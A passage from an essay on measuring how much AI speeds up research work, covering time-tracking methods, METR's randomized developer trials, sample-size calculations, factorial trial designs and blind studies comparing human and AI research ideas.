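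Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner but gave a wrong answer 24.5 percentage points more often. By the formula, GPT-4 saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to undo. That is longer than the 37.7 minutes the whole task took without AI, but few wrong answers that reach a client can be undone that quickly.

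### Which measure suits which decision

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| When will a project with a fixed plan finish? | Old-task uplift |
| How much of the current workload could staff keep up if they lost access to AI? | New-task uplift |
| Are the tools worth their cost, and how much more are researchers contributing? | Value uplift |
| Has AI made one stage faster? | Old-task uplift on a fixed list of products, with rework charged to its source |

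METR considers value the closest of the three to what matters for research progress and has built survey questions around it, but value is also the hardest to measure. When value can't be estimated, researchers can report old-task and new-task uplift as a range if the assumptions behind the inequality seem roughly right. A range of 33% to 50% is narrow enough for most decisions, but if the range is 67% to 200%, researchers need to look at what people are doing with the extra time.

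Any study should also state how it chose its tasks. METR suspects that the tasks in its developer trials fell between the old and new mixes. In the later trial, 30% to 50% of the developers METR asked were withholding some tasks. For a stage, it is safest to list the products before anyone uses the agent (for example, one question set without duplicates and twelve named experiments) and to stop timing only when the next stage can use those products.

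## Recording where researchers' time goes

The split of 8, 20 and 12 days in the weak-supervision project is invented. A real study has to record people at work, and fairly small errors in the recorded times matter. If ideation takes 15% of a researcher's time, speeding up everything else without limit makes her at most 6.7 times faster, compared with at most 4 times if ideation takes 25%.

### Diaries, prompts, recordings and logs

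The simplest method is an end-of-day diary. The researcher goes through her day in order and writes down what she did, when, and what it was for. This takes perhaps ten minutes, or about 2% of an 8-hour day. She knows why she opened a file, so she can apply the intended-product rule better than any observer. But she will forget short interruptions and round the times of everything else, so her entries will be accurate to about half an hour at best.

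Asking people about a typical week takes even less effort but probably gives worse data. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR asked respondents to divide their work time among activities. Impossible answers to this question were by far the most common data-quality problem, even though METR flagged people only if the lower bounds of their shares added up to 150% or more.

Experience sampling avoids relying on memory. A researcher's phone buzzes at random moments, and she records what she is doing and what it is for. Psychologists began doing this with pagers in the 1970s. Each answer takes a few seconds, and she can respond even on a walk. The main drawback is that the prompts interrupt her. She may also ignore them when she is thinking hard, which would bias the results by undercounting that time, and sending more prompts wouldn't fix this.

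Screen recordings give much finer detail, but somebody has to watch them and label the activity. Passive logs are software records of which window is active and when the researcher types. Once the software is running, each additional day of logging takes almost no extra work, but the logs don't show what the researcher is using a tool for. If a PDF stays open for an hour, the researcher could be working on ideation or analysis, or taking a break.

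| Method | Cost | Resolution | Main error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-day diary | About 10 minutes a day | Half an hour | Forgotten switches, rounded times | Short interruptions |
| Random prompts | Seconds per answer, plus the interruption | Single moments, which give shares only in bulk | Ignored prompts | The order and length of tasks |
| Labelled screen recordings | Many hours of skilled labelling | About 10 seconds | Wrong guesses about purpose | Everything off the screen |
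| Passive logs | Setup and privacy safeguards | Seconds | Open windows that nobody is using | Purpose, and everything off the screen |

Recordings and logs both miss work done away from the computer, which distorts estimates of ideation time the most. Suppose a researcher spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on ideation, 5 of them at a whiteboard or walking around the block. The log covers only the other 35 hours, 3 of which are ideation, so ideation appears to take 9% of her time instead of 20%. If AI speeds up everything except ideation, the estimated ceiling on her overall speedup is then nearly 12x instead of 5x.

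A few randomly timed prompts can correct for this if the researcher also reports whether she is at a computer. The study still needs a rule for ideas that come outside working hours. The safest rule is to count time only within the hours she says she is working, and to record other ideas separately as events with no duration. Otherwise, if she thinks about her project all weekend, her ideation share will depend mostly on whether she feels that thinking counts as work.

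### How many prompts a study needs

In the original 40-day project, ideation takes 8 days, or 20%. To estimate a share p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the number of answered prompts needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.2 and d = 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025 ≈ 246 prompts, or about six a day for the whole project. Sampling only the first week would greatly overstate the time she spends on ideation, because she does most of it at the start. If she answers 80% of the prompts, the phone has to send 308 prompts.

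Agents make this harder. When an agent cuts the project to 24 days, ideation rises to a third of the total time, and the same precision requires 342 answers, or about 14 a day. Most people would stop answering at that rate.

Comparing two periods also takes more data. With 246 answers from before AI and 246 from after, and shares near 20% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 492 answers in each period.

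Spreading the prompts over a group helps, but less than one might hope. Ten researchers who answer 25 prompts each give 250 answers, which is enough to describe those ten people over the weeks of the study. It isn't enough to describe researchers in general, because answers from one person resemble each other. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.1, then k people who answer m prompts each provide only as much information as

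km / (1 + 0.1(m − 1))

independent answers. For ten people this can never exceed 100, however often their phones buzz. With 34 people and 25 prompts each it comes to 250. So a study that wants to generalise should recruit more people before it sends more prompts.

### METR's screen recordings

The most detailed public breakdown comes from software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers usually recorded their screens, and METR had people label 128 of the recordings by hand. These covered 143 hours, or 29% of the time the developers spent.

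The labellers had to know how to program and how to use Cursor, the AI code editor that most of the developers worked in. They marked the start and end of each activity to within about 10 seconds, using 27 categories in eight groups:

- writing code
- testing and debugging
- reading or searching for information
- managing code versions and the working environment
- prompting an AI
- waiting for its output
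- reviewing that output
- being idle or doing something else

Even at this level of detail, labellers need rules. People constantly switch between reading and writing code, for example, so labellers marked a stretch as writing if writing filled more than half of it. METR checked one submission in ten and paid a bonus for accuracy.

Becker and colleagues then dropped recordings where the developer had cheated, where the video was broken for more than a tenth of its length, or where its length differed from the developer's own time report by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours, with about two-fifths of the labelled video unused. Similar studies would probably lose a similar share.

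When the developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a smaller share reading and searching. They spent the difference prompting, waiting and reviewing. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. The share of time they were idle also rose somewhat.

A stage's share of total time can fall even when people spend just as long on it. For example, 40 minutes of coding is 40% of a 100-minute task but 34% of a 119-minute task. This is why Becker and colleagues also report average minutes, and any before-and-after comparison of stages should do the same.

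The extra idle time is the hardest result to interpret for anyone studying ideation. The labelling instructions distinguish developers who seem to be thinking about what to do next from those who seem to have left the computer, but both can look like a still screen on a recording. Developers may have spent the extra idle time thinking hard about whether to trust the AI's code, or they may have been distracted. One developer said he spent the waiting time on Twitter.

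The sample is skewed because METR labelled shorter recordings first and many developers didn't record small fixes after a code review. The developers also arrived with a list of tasks, most of them under two hours, so they had largely decided what to do before the recording began, and nearly everything on the videos is implementation. The breakdown is useful for seeing how AI changes the way developers divide their time within that stage, but it gives almost no information about how much of a researcher's month the stage takes up.

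On tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% using video length and 24% using the developers' own time reports. So people can apparently time a whole task well enough to compare two conditions, but this doesn't show that they could divide the same task into coding, reading and thinking.

### When several agents work at once

Waiting took only 4% of the time in early 2025, when one developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. Agents now work for much longer at a stretch. In its update on a later trial, METR (2026) reported that some developers struggled to say how long a task had taken because they often worked on an unrelated one while the agent ran. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

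In a hypothetical hour of this kind, a researcher spends 10 minutes instructing an agent on project A and 5 minutes instructing another on project B. She plans project C for 25 minutes, then reviews the first agent's code for 15. For the last 5 minutes, she watches the second agent's run, which is still going.

| Project | Minutes from start to finish | Minutes of her attention |
|---|---:|---:|
| A (implementation) | 55 | 25 |
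| B (implementation) | 50 | 10 |
| C (ideation) | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 130 | 60 |

If she times each task from start to finish, the times for one hour of work add up to 130 minutes. Suppose the code for project A would have taken her 75 minutes by hand. The speedup is then 1.4 using the time in the first column and 3 using the time in the second. Some of the impossible answers in METR's survey may come from people who answered honestly but counted their time as in the first column.

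The following rules keep the records consistent:

- Each minute of attention goes to one project and one stage, so that a day always adds up to the hours worked.
- Waiting for an agent is recorded in the same way as waiting for compute, with a flag on any time she spends watching the screen.
- Time spent rereading an agent's output to remember where things stood belongs to the project she is returning to.
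- If work serves several projects, such as a shared dataset, she splits it in proportions fixed beforehand, or equally if she has no better idea.

These rules still miss the time lost to divided attention. If a researcher plans project C badly because she keeps glancing at project A, the records show fast implementation for A and slow ideation for C. The lost minutes should count toward project A, like any other rework, but nobody can measure them from a timesheet. A study could instead ask some researchers to run only one agent at a time on randomly chosen days and see whether their planning takes less time.

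### What is known about AI researchers

There seems to be no public data measuring how AI researchers divided their time among research stages both before and after they had AI. METR's survey included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, but METR says it lacked the capacity to analyse their time allocations in its write-up. The pre-AI baseline is also getting harder to measure, because few people want to work without AI, and records from earlier years, such as calendars and code histories, capture meetings and programming far better than thinking.

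Chan and colleagues propose a time-tracking tool that would at least let companies start collecting this data now. They suggest eight categories of ordinary research work, including formulating hypotheses and designing experiments, writing and debugging code, running experiments, analysing results, and reading papers. Three more cover work with AI: directing coding assistants, reviewing AI output, and debugging the AI's behaviour. Companies would report the mean and median share of time researchers spend on each category and track these figures over time.

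For measuring time spent at each research stage, the three AI categories would work better as flags, like the flag for review time. If much of the work moves into those categories, the record will show that automation is happening but not at which stage.

Reporting both the mean and the median share of time for each stage is sensible, but only the means always sum to 100%. If three researchers split their time among ideation, implementation and analysis as 10/80/10, 10/20/70 and 70/20/10, the median shares are 10%, 20% and 10%, which sum to 40%. The mean shares are 30%, 40% and 30%.

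Chan and colleagues rate this metric as moderately feasible, since someone has to write the software and employees may reasonably object to it. Detailed time categories could also reveal a company's strategy. They also warn that the share of time spent on each activity can change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a team with a deadline to release a model will do a lot of implementation whatever tools it has.

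### The materials-science study that MIT disowned

A November 2024 paper seemed to have this kind of before-and-after record, though for materials scientists. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) claimed to have followed 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company that gave its teams an AI materials-design tool at randomly assigned times. The scientists supposedly logged their activities for administrative purposes. A language model then sorted more than 1.6 million entries into idea generation, judgement, experimentation and other activities.

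In the paper's claimed results, idea generation fell from nearly half of the scientists' time to under 16%, and time spent assessing candidate materials rose by 74%. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to the paper.

In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and said that the author was no longer at MIT. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in the paper, had raised concerns with MIT and said that nobody should rely on the paper's results. MIT cited student privacy law and did not disclose the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell exactly what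 was wrong with the data. None of the paper's figures belong in an estimate of how researchers divide their time.

The paper would have passed many ordinary checks. It gives an average of 7.8 log entries per scientist per week. Over four years, 1,018 scientists would produce about 1.65 million entries at that rate, which agrees with the stated total. Toner-Rodgers also described testing the language model's labels against hand-coded examples and a survey of the scientists. But a classifier can only be as good as the log it reads, and consistent arithmetic doesn't show that anyone kept the log. (A reader might still have wondered about the resolution. At 7.8 entries in a 40-hour week, each entry covers about five hours, which is very coarse for separating having an idea from judging one.)

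Stage data therefore needs checks on where it came from, done by somebody outside the research team:

- The organisation that supplied the records confirms directly to the reviewer that they exist and that it handed them over.
- The team keeps an untouched export with the original timestamps, plus a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.
- The reviewer picks entries at random and traces each to an independent record of the same day, such as a calendar, a code change or an equipment booking.
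- A second person labels a random sample of entries from the raw text, without seeing the classifier's answers.

Companies will rarely publish their staff's activity logs, so a reviewer may have to check them under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can inspect part of METR's trial without one. Becker and colleagues name most of the code repositories, whose histories are public, and METR has released the trial's dataset. But METR promised the developers not to share their recordings outside the organisation, so outsiders can't relabel the videos to check whether the reported shares of time are accurate.

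## Running controlled trials of implementation work

In its early-2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task to estimate how long implementation would have taken without it. This remains the best-documented trial of implementation work. METR had trouble repeating it later that year because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### A coin toss for every task

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and contained over a million lines of code. The trial covered 246 issues (bugs to fix, features to add and similar jobs), which mostly went through the same steps:

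1. The developer listed an issue they already wanted to work on, and split it up if it would take more than two hours.
2. They forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss allowed or forbade AI for that issue.
4. They did the work, another contributor usually reviewed it, and they made any changes the reviewer asked for.
5. They reported how much time they had spent before and after the review.

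If the toss allowed AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. If the toss forbade AI, they could use search engines but no generative AI, not even to autocomplete a line. METR paid them by the hour, at $150, because paying per issue might have tempted them to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

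Because developers described each issue before the toss, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Some earlier trials instead counted lines of code or pull requests. Those counts rise if AI writes longer code that does the same thing, or if developers split one change into several pull requests. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, though a typical study used only five. A team that picks its measures after seeing the data can probably find one that makes AI look helpful and another that doesn't.

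### What the 19% slowdown covers

The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. The first group took 34% longer on average, but part of that gap was bad luck. The coin had given AI slightly harder issues, which developers had expected to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

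log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the toss allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the forecast missed. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. As a stage speedup, that is 1/1.19, or 0.84. (The developers themselves still believed that AI had made them faster.)

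The 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI. Developers used no AI in about 16% of the recorded issues where they were allowed to, and they used it in 3 of the 54 recorded issues where they weren't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against the label "uplift study" partly because the label leaves out the estimand, the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. For METR's trial, the estimand is the change in average completion time when experienced developers are allowed to use early-2025 AI tools on short tasks in large projects they know very well.

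It is unusually hard for AI to help in that setting. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and several said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years. AI also seemed to slow them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Our researcher is in nearly the opposite position when she writes training code for a new study. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code.

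### Why METR distrusted its second trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming more widely used. It covered 57 developers and over 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Ten of the developers had also taken part in that trial.

| Group | Change in task time | Confidence interval | Stage speedup |
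|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR was more worried about the developers and tasks missing from the data. Besides the developers who withheld tasks, more people than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Some participants didn't finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made working without AI less appealing.

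These problems mostly make AI look less useful than it is. The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones AI would help most, and if developers abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the average time without AI comes out too low. It is less clear which way the result is biased by the unreliable times of developers running several agents, or by the differences in quality that some developers noticed between their work with AI and without it. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

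Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. For example, a developer might have ten tasks, nine that take 2 hours each by hand and on which AI saves 6% of the time, and one of these 20-hour tasks. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of about 50%. If the developer withheld the 20-hour task, the measured saving would be only 6%.

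Even with all ten tasks included, METR's regression would estimate a saving of about 25% instead of 50%, because it weights all tasks equally regardless of length. A stage speedup compares total times, so when AI's effect varies this much between tasks, researchers should report the totals as well.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis of METR's published data, looks for variation of this kind. AI reduced task time by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated benefit saved 25%. The reanalysis then assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and resemble the most favourable ones in the data, which gives an overall saving of 20%.

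The direction of these results fits METR's explanation, but the figures are fragile. The author chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, gave no margins of error, and says that the 20% is not a best guess. It could easily be too low, because the missing tasks may not resemble any task in the data, and the 20-hour job certainly doesn't.

### How many tasks a trial needs

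Completion times vary widely even without AI, so small trials can easily miss a real effect. If the logarithm of completion time has a standard deviation σ of 1, a task one standard deviation above the average takes about 2.7 times as long as a typical one. To detect a 20% time saving, each arm of the trial (AI allowed or AI forbidden) needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln 0.8)²

tasks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real. Since ln 0.8 is −0.223, this comes to 15.68 / 0.0498 ≈ 315, so it is sensible to plan for 320 tasks per arm, or 640 in total.

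Forecasts can reduce this number considerably. The confidence interval in METR's first trial implies that about 0.6 of standard deviation remained after accounting for the developers' forecasts.

| Time saved by AI | Tasks per arm if σ = 1 | Tasks per arm if σ = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,410 | 510 |
| 20% | 315 | 115 |
| 50% | 33 | 12 |

So METR's 246 issues were about enough to detect a 20% change. Other trials may need more tasks, because METR's were short and its developers knew the projects well enough to forecast accurately. If σ is 1 before adjusting for forecasts, and forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with actual times (on the log scale), a trial still needs about 200 tasks per arm to detect the same change.

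A trial of tools that double people's speed needs very few tasks (last row of the table), but those are the tools people least want to give up. Using 8,000 tasks instead of 800 in METR's late-2025 trial would have narrowed the interval but left the estimate biased.

### Three ways to redesign the trial

Among the alternatives METR has considered are giving everyone a fixed task, running shorter and more intensive trials, and randomising people instead of tasks.

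A fixed task prevents people from withholding the work that AI would help with most, and the organisers know exactly what counts as finished. However, the result depends heavily on the choice of task, and participants lose the advantage of knowing their own code. The task also has to be hard enough that some people don't finish it but easy enough that they still make progress. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of people doing data science with an agent, achieved this by adapting a take-home test that job applicants had been given several days to do without AI. Participants' solutions ranged from 0% to 100% complete, with a median of 50%.

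A short, intensive trial requires people to give up AI for a few days at most, possibly for higher pay, so more people will probably agree to take part and follow the rules. But such a trial can't measure how people improve with a tool over several months, and it ends before most errors cause rework.

Randomising by person means that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing, so they no longer have a reason to sort their tasks by how much AI would help. But METR expects even more people to refuse, since half of the participants would have to give up AI completely. This design also needs far more data, because each person, fast or slow, is now in only one arm. If each person does 20 tasks and the correlation between two tasks by the same person is 0.1, the number of tasks needed per arm rises from 320 to about 930, or 47 people per arm.

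A fixed task in a short session looks like the best compromise for research code, and METR has now piloted one. In the research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), every participant received the same script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further) and had eight hours of active working time to make the script run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

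This design holds quality constant by measuring the time people need to reach the same result. Nobody has to work without AI, but this means the 1.8 compares two models and isn't an uplift over no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on this script as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast, but somebody would have to measure the Opus 4.6 speedup. The ratio could also change with a different target result, such as the one Opus 4.6 users reached after four hours. One script is also a narrow sample of research code, especially since making a program faster gives an agent a clear number to improve.

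Researchers can't easily replace a controlled trial with a no-AI comparison drawn from ordinary records. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the AI system of that name, analyses 739 development tasks for which staff clearly said whether they had used AI. They had used it in 713. The other 26 were probably unusual, so they would make a poor comparison group.

### Switching AI on and off at each stage

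All of these trials measure the effect of AI on implementation alone. To compare stages, researchers can toss a separate coin for the ideation, implementation and analysis stages of each project to decide whether to use AI in that stage. This factorial design produces eight conditions, from no AI at any stage to AI at every stage.

The table uses made-up numbers to show what such a trial might find for our researcher's 40-day project. AI cuts ideation from 8 days to 6 and implementation from 20 to 4. Analysis without AI takes 12 days if she wrote the code herself but 15 if an agent wrote it, because she then has to work out what the code does before she can interpret an odd result. Analysis with AI takes 6 days in both cases, since the agent can explain the code.

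| AI used for | Ideation (days) | Implementation (days) | Analysis (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 8 | 20 | 12 | 40 |
| Ideation | 6 | 20 | 12 | 38 |
| Implementation | 8 | 4 | 15 | 27 |
| Analysis | 8 | 20 | 6 | 34 |
| Ideation and implementation | 6 | 4 | 15 | 25 |
| Ideation and analysis | 6 | 20 | 6 | 32 |
| Implementation and analysis | 8 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| All three | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |

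AI for implementation alone saves 13 days, and AI for analysis alone saves 6. Using both saves 22 days, 3 more than the sum. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of AI at one stage depends on whether the researcher also has it at another. Two separate trials, one for each stage, would miss those 3 days. They could also miss an interaction that makes the combined benefit smaller than the sum, for example if an agent overlooks during analysis a mistake it made during implementation.

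Interactions are better looked for in days than in percentages of the total. Suppose the agent's code caused no extra analysis work, so that the two savings were 16 and 6 days and added up. The project would then take 60% as long with AI for implementation, 85% as long with AI for analysis, and 45% as long with both. Multiplying 60% by 85% gives 51%, so an analysis of percentages would find an interaction where there was none.

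There is some evidence that stages affect each other. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment with 59 computer science students, those who used a coding agent were productive but understood their code less well than those who used a chatbot, which made it harder for them to extend. Borg (2025) reports a related experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a program with or without AI, and others then extended the resulting code without AI. The second group took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the code they extended had been written with AI.

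The results may differ because Borg gave the second task to new people, who had to learn the code from scratch whoever had written it, but the students missed the understanding they would otherwise have gained in the first task. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different tools and tasks. Our researcher is more like the students, because she analyses results from her own code.

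AI coding tools can also affect people other than their users, such as code reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted these tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Firms choose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but few trials run long enough to show a backlog building up.

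A factorial trial needs fewer projects than a separate trial for each stage. Each stage's effect comes from comparing the half of the projects that had AI at that stage with the half that didn't, so every project counts towards all three comparisons. If σ is 1 for the time spent on each stage, 640 projects are enough to detect a 20% saving at any stage, whereas three separate trials would need 1,920 in total. The same 640 projects are also enough to detect whether AI in implementation makes analysis 20% faster or slower on average. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many projects, or 2,560, because it requires comparing differences between quarters of the data.

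A realistic trial would use miniature studies of about two days each, with a fixed topic and a small computing budget, instead of 640 projects of 40 days each. If forecasts reduce σ to 0.6, about 230 miniature studies would be enough to detect the main effects. Thirty researchers could do eight each, one in every condition, in random order. This would take each person 16 working days, and their pay would total $192,000 at the lower of METR's two hourly rates or $576,000 at the higher. The trial would detect interactions only if they were very large.

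Song and colleagues also compared conditions stage by stage, but each condition applied to the whole project, so they couldn't separate the effect of AI in one stage from its effect in the next. They had only seven participants, who reported from memory on their work without AI.

The organisers would need to control when participants have access to AI. A researcher could end the ideation stage by submitting her design, and only then learn whether she may use AI for implementation. If she knew earlier, she might choose a design that suits the AI. That is a benefit of AI, but it would make the implementation tasks differ between conditions. If an odd result sends her back to ideation, the AI access rule for that stage should apply again. Screen recordings can catch some cheating, but they won't show her asking a chatbot for ideas on her phone.

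## Testing ideation and analysis by the quality of the result

Timing is a suitable measure for implementation because researchers can usually check finished code immediately, which they can't do with an idea. If our researcher settles on a bad hypothesis in 2 days instead of 8, her timesheet shows a fourfold speedup in ideation, even though she then spends a month implementing and analysing something that was never going to work.

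Suppose half of her projects produce a useful result. At 40 days per project, each useful result takes 80 days. A chatbot then cuts ideation to 2 days, so a project takes 34 days, but she chooses less carefully and only 40% of projects succeed. Each useful result then takes 34 / 0.4 = 85 days. A fall in her success rate from 50% to 42.5% would be enough to cancel the time saved. Measuring only the time per project can also miss a benefit. If AI saved no time but raised her success rate to 60%, each useful result would take 67 days, an uplift of 1.2.

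The same goes for analysis, where the quickest method is to accept the first explanation that comes to mind. Studies of ideation and analysis therefore need to score the quality of what people produce.

### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known blind comparison of human and AI ideas. Its results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but later studies still use its methods and data. Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each researcher wrote one proposal for a new prompting method, a way of instructing a language model. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, using the same template.

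A model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and an author checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Finally, 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

The AI ideas scored higher for novelty, at 5.64 against 4.84, and the difference was significant in all three statistical tests. They also scored somewhat higher for excitement. They scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

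The human side of this comparison was weaker than it looks. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought up their idea for the study, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 candidates per topic and submitted its favourites. (Only about 200 of each 4,000 were not near-duplicates, so a group of researchers who all ask the same model may end up with much the same ideas.)

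The reviews were also noisy. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and checked whether the two halves agreed on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter. The two halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 66% to 72% for reviewers of finished conference papers. The overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility, so a high rating mostly meant that reviewers found the idea exciting.

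### Carrying the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had experts carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 experts one idea within the expert's preferred topics, without revealing whether it was one of the 19 human ideas or the 24 AI ideas. The experts had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the method itself. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code blind.

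| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but these final differences are not statistically significant when the analysis uses one average score per idea. The data show that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

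Much of the drop probably came from reviewers having more information after execution. Beforehand, several had assumed that the proposed method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it did, and noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six AI proposals included human evaluation of the outputs, which the experts replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six doesn't change the conclusion.

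The experts spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ideas, so a study that only timed the projects would have favoured the AI. The early ratings would also have been a poor guide, because most correlated only weakly with the final scores, and the excitement ratings for AI ideas correlated negatively.

Si and colleagues tested only prompting ideas, which take few resources to try, and the ideas came from a 2024 model. The rule against changing the method also makes the test harsher than ordinary research, because researchers who see an idea failing in the first week usually alter or drop it.

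Studies from 2026 use newer models and still find a tension between originality and feasibility. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) ran several idea-generating systems on the same model, GPT-5.4. The 2024 agent's method scored 7.2 out of 10 for originality and 4.4 for feasibility, while the idea stage of The AI Scientist, an automated research system, scored 4.7 and 7.9. Models gave these scores, and the originality scores correlated at only 0.36 to 0.38 with the expert ratings from the 2024 study.

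In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 AI-generated papers with 41 human papers from two leading journals and attributed 71% of the quality gap to ideas and 29% to execution. The human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution, and 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) is 71%. This calculation assumes that a standard deviation in ideas matters as much as one in execution, which nobody has shown. Models did all the scoring here too. Those that scored ideas were trained on where past papers were published, and the human papers had already been accepted by top journals, so the size of the gap in ideas is hard to trust.

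*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) checks how closely AI ideas match those in human papers. The best AI idea for each paper matched 42% of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 12% of those about the method. A different method isn't necessarily worse, so these results are only weak evidence about quality. None of these three studies had people carry out the ideas and other people judge the results, so they can't show whether newer models have closed the gap that appeared in 2025.

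### Choosing the next step

Researchers also need ideas in the middle of a project, when a run fails or a score looks wrong. Anthropic tested whether Claude could help at such points, using records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Various Claude models proposed a next step based only on the work up to that moment. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

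The best model from November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best from April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic reads this as an early sign that models are getting better at judgement calls in research, but says the test is not a like-for-like comparison with people because the company deliberately chose moments where the human's choice had room for improvement.

That selection matters a great deal, because on a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates applied to all of a researcher's decisions, more than 68% of those decisions would have to be detours for the model to win at least half. The real share is presumably much lower, since researchers who took detours that often would get very little done.

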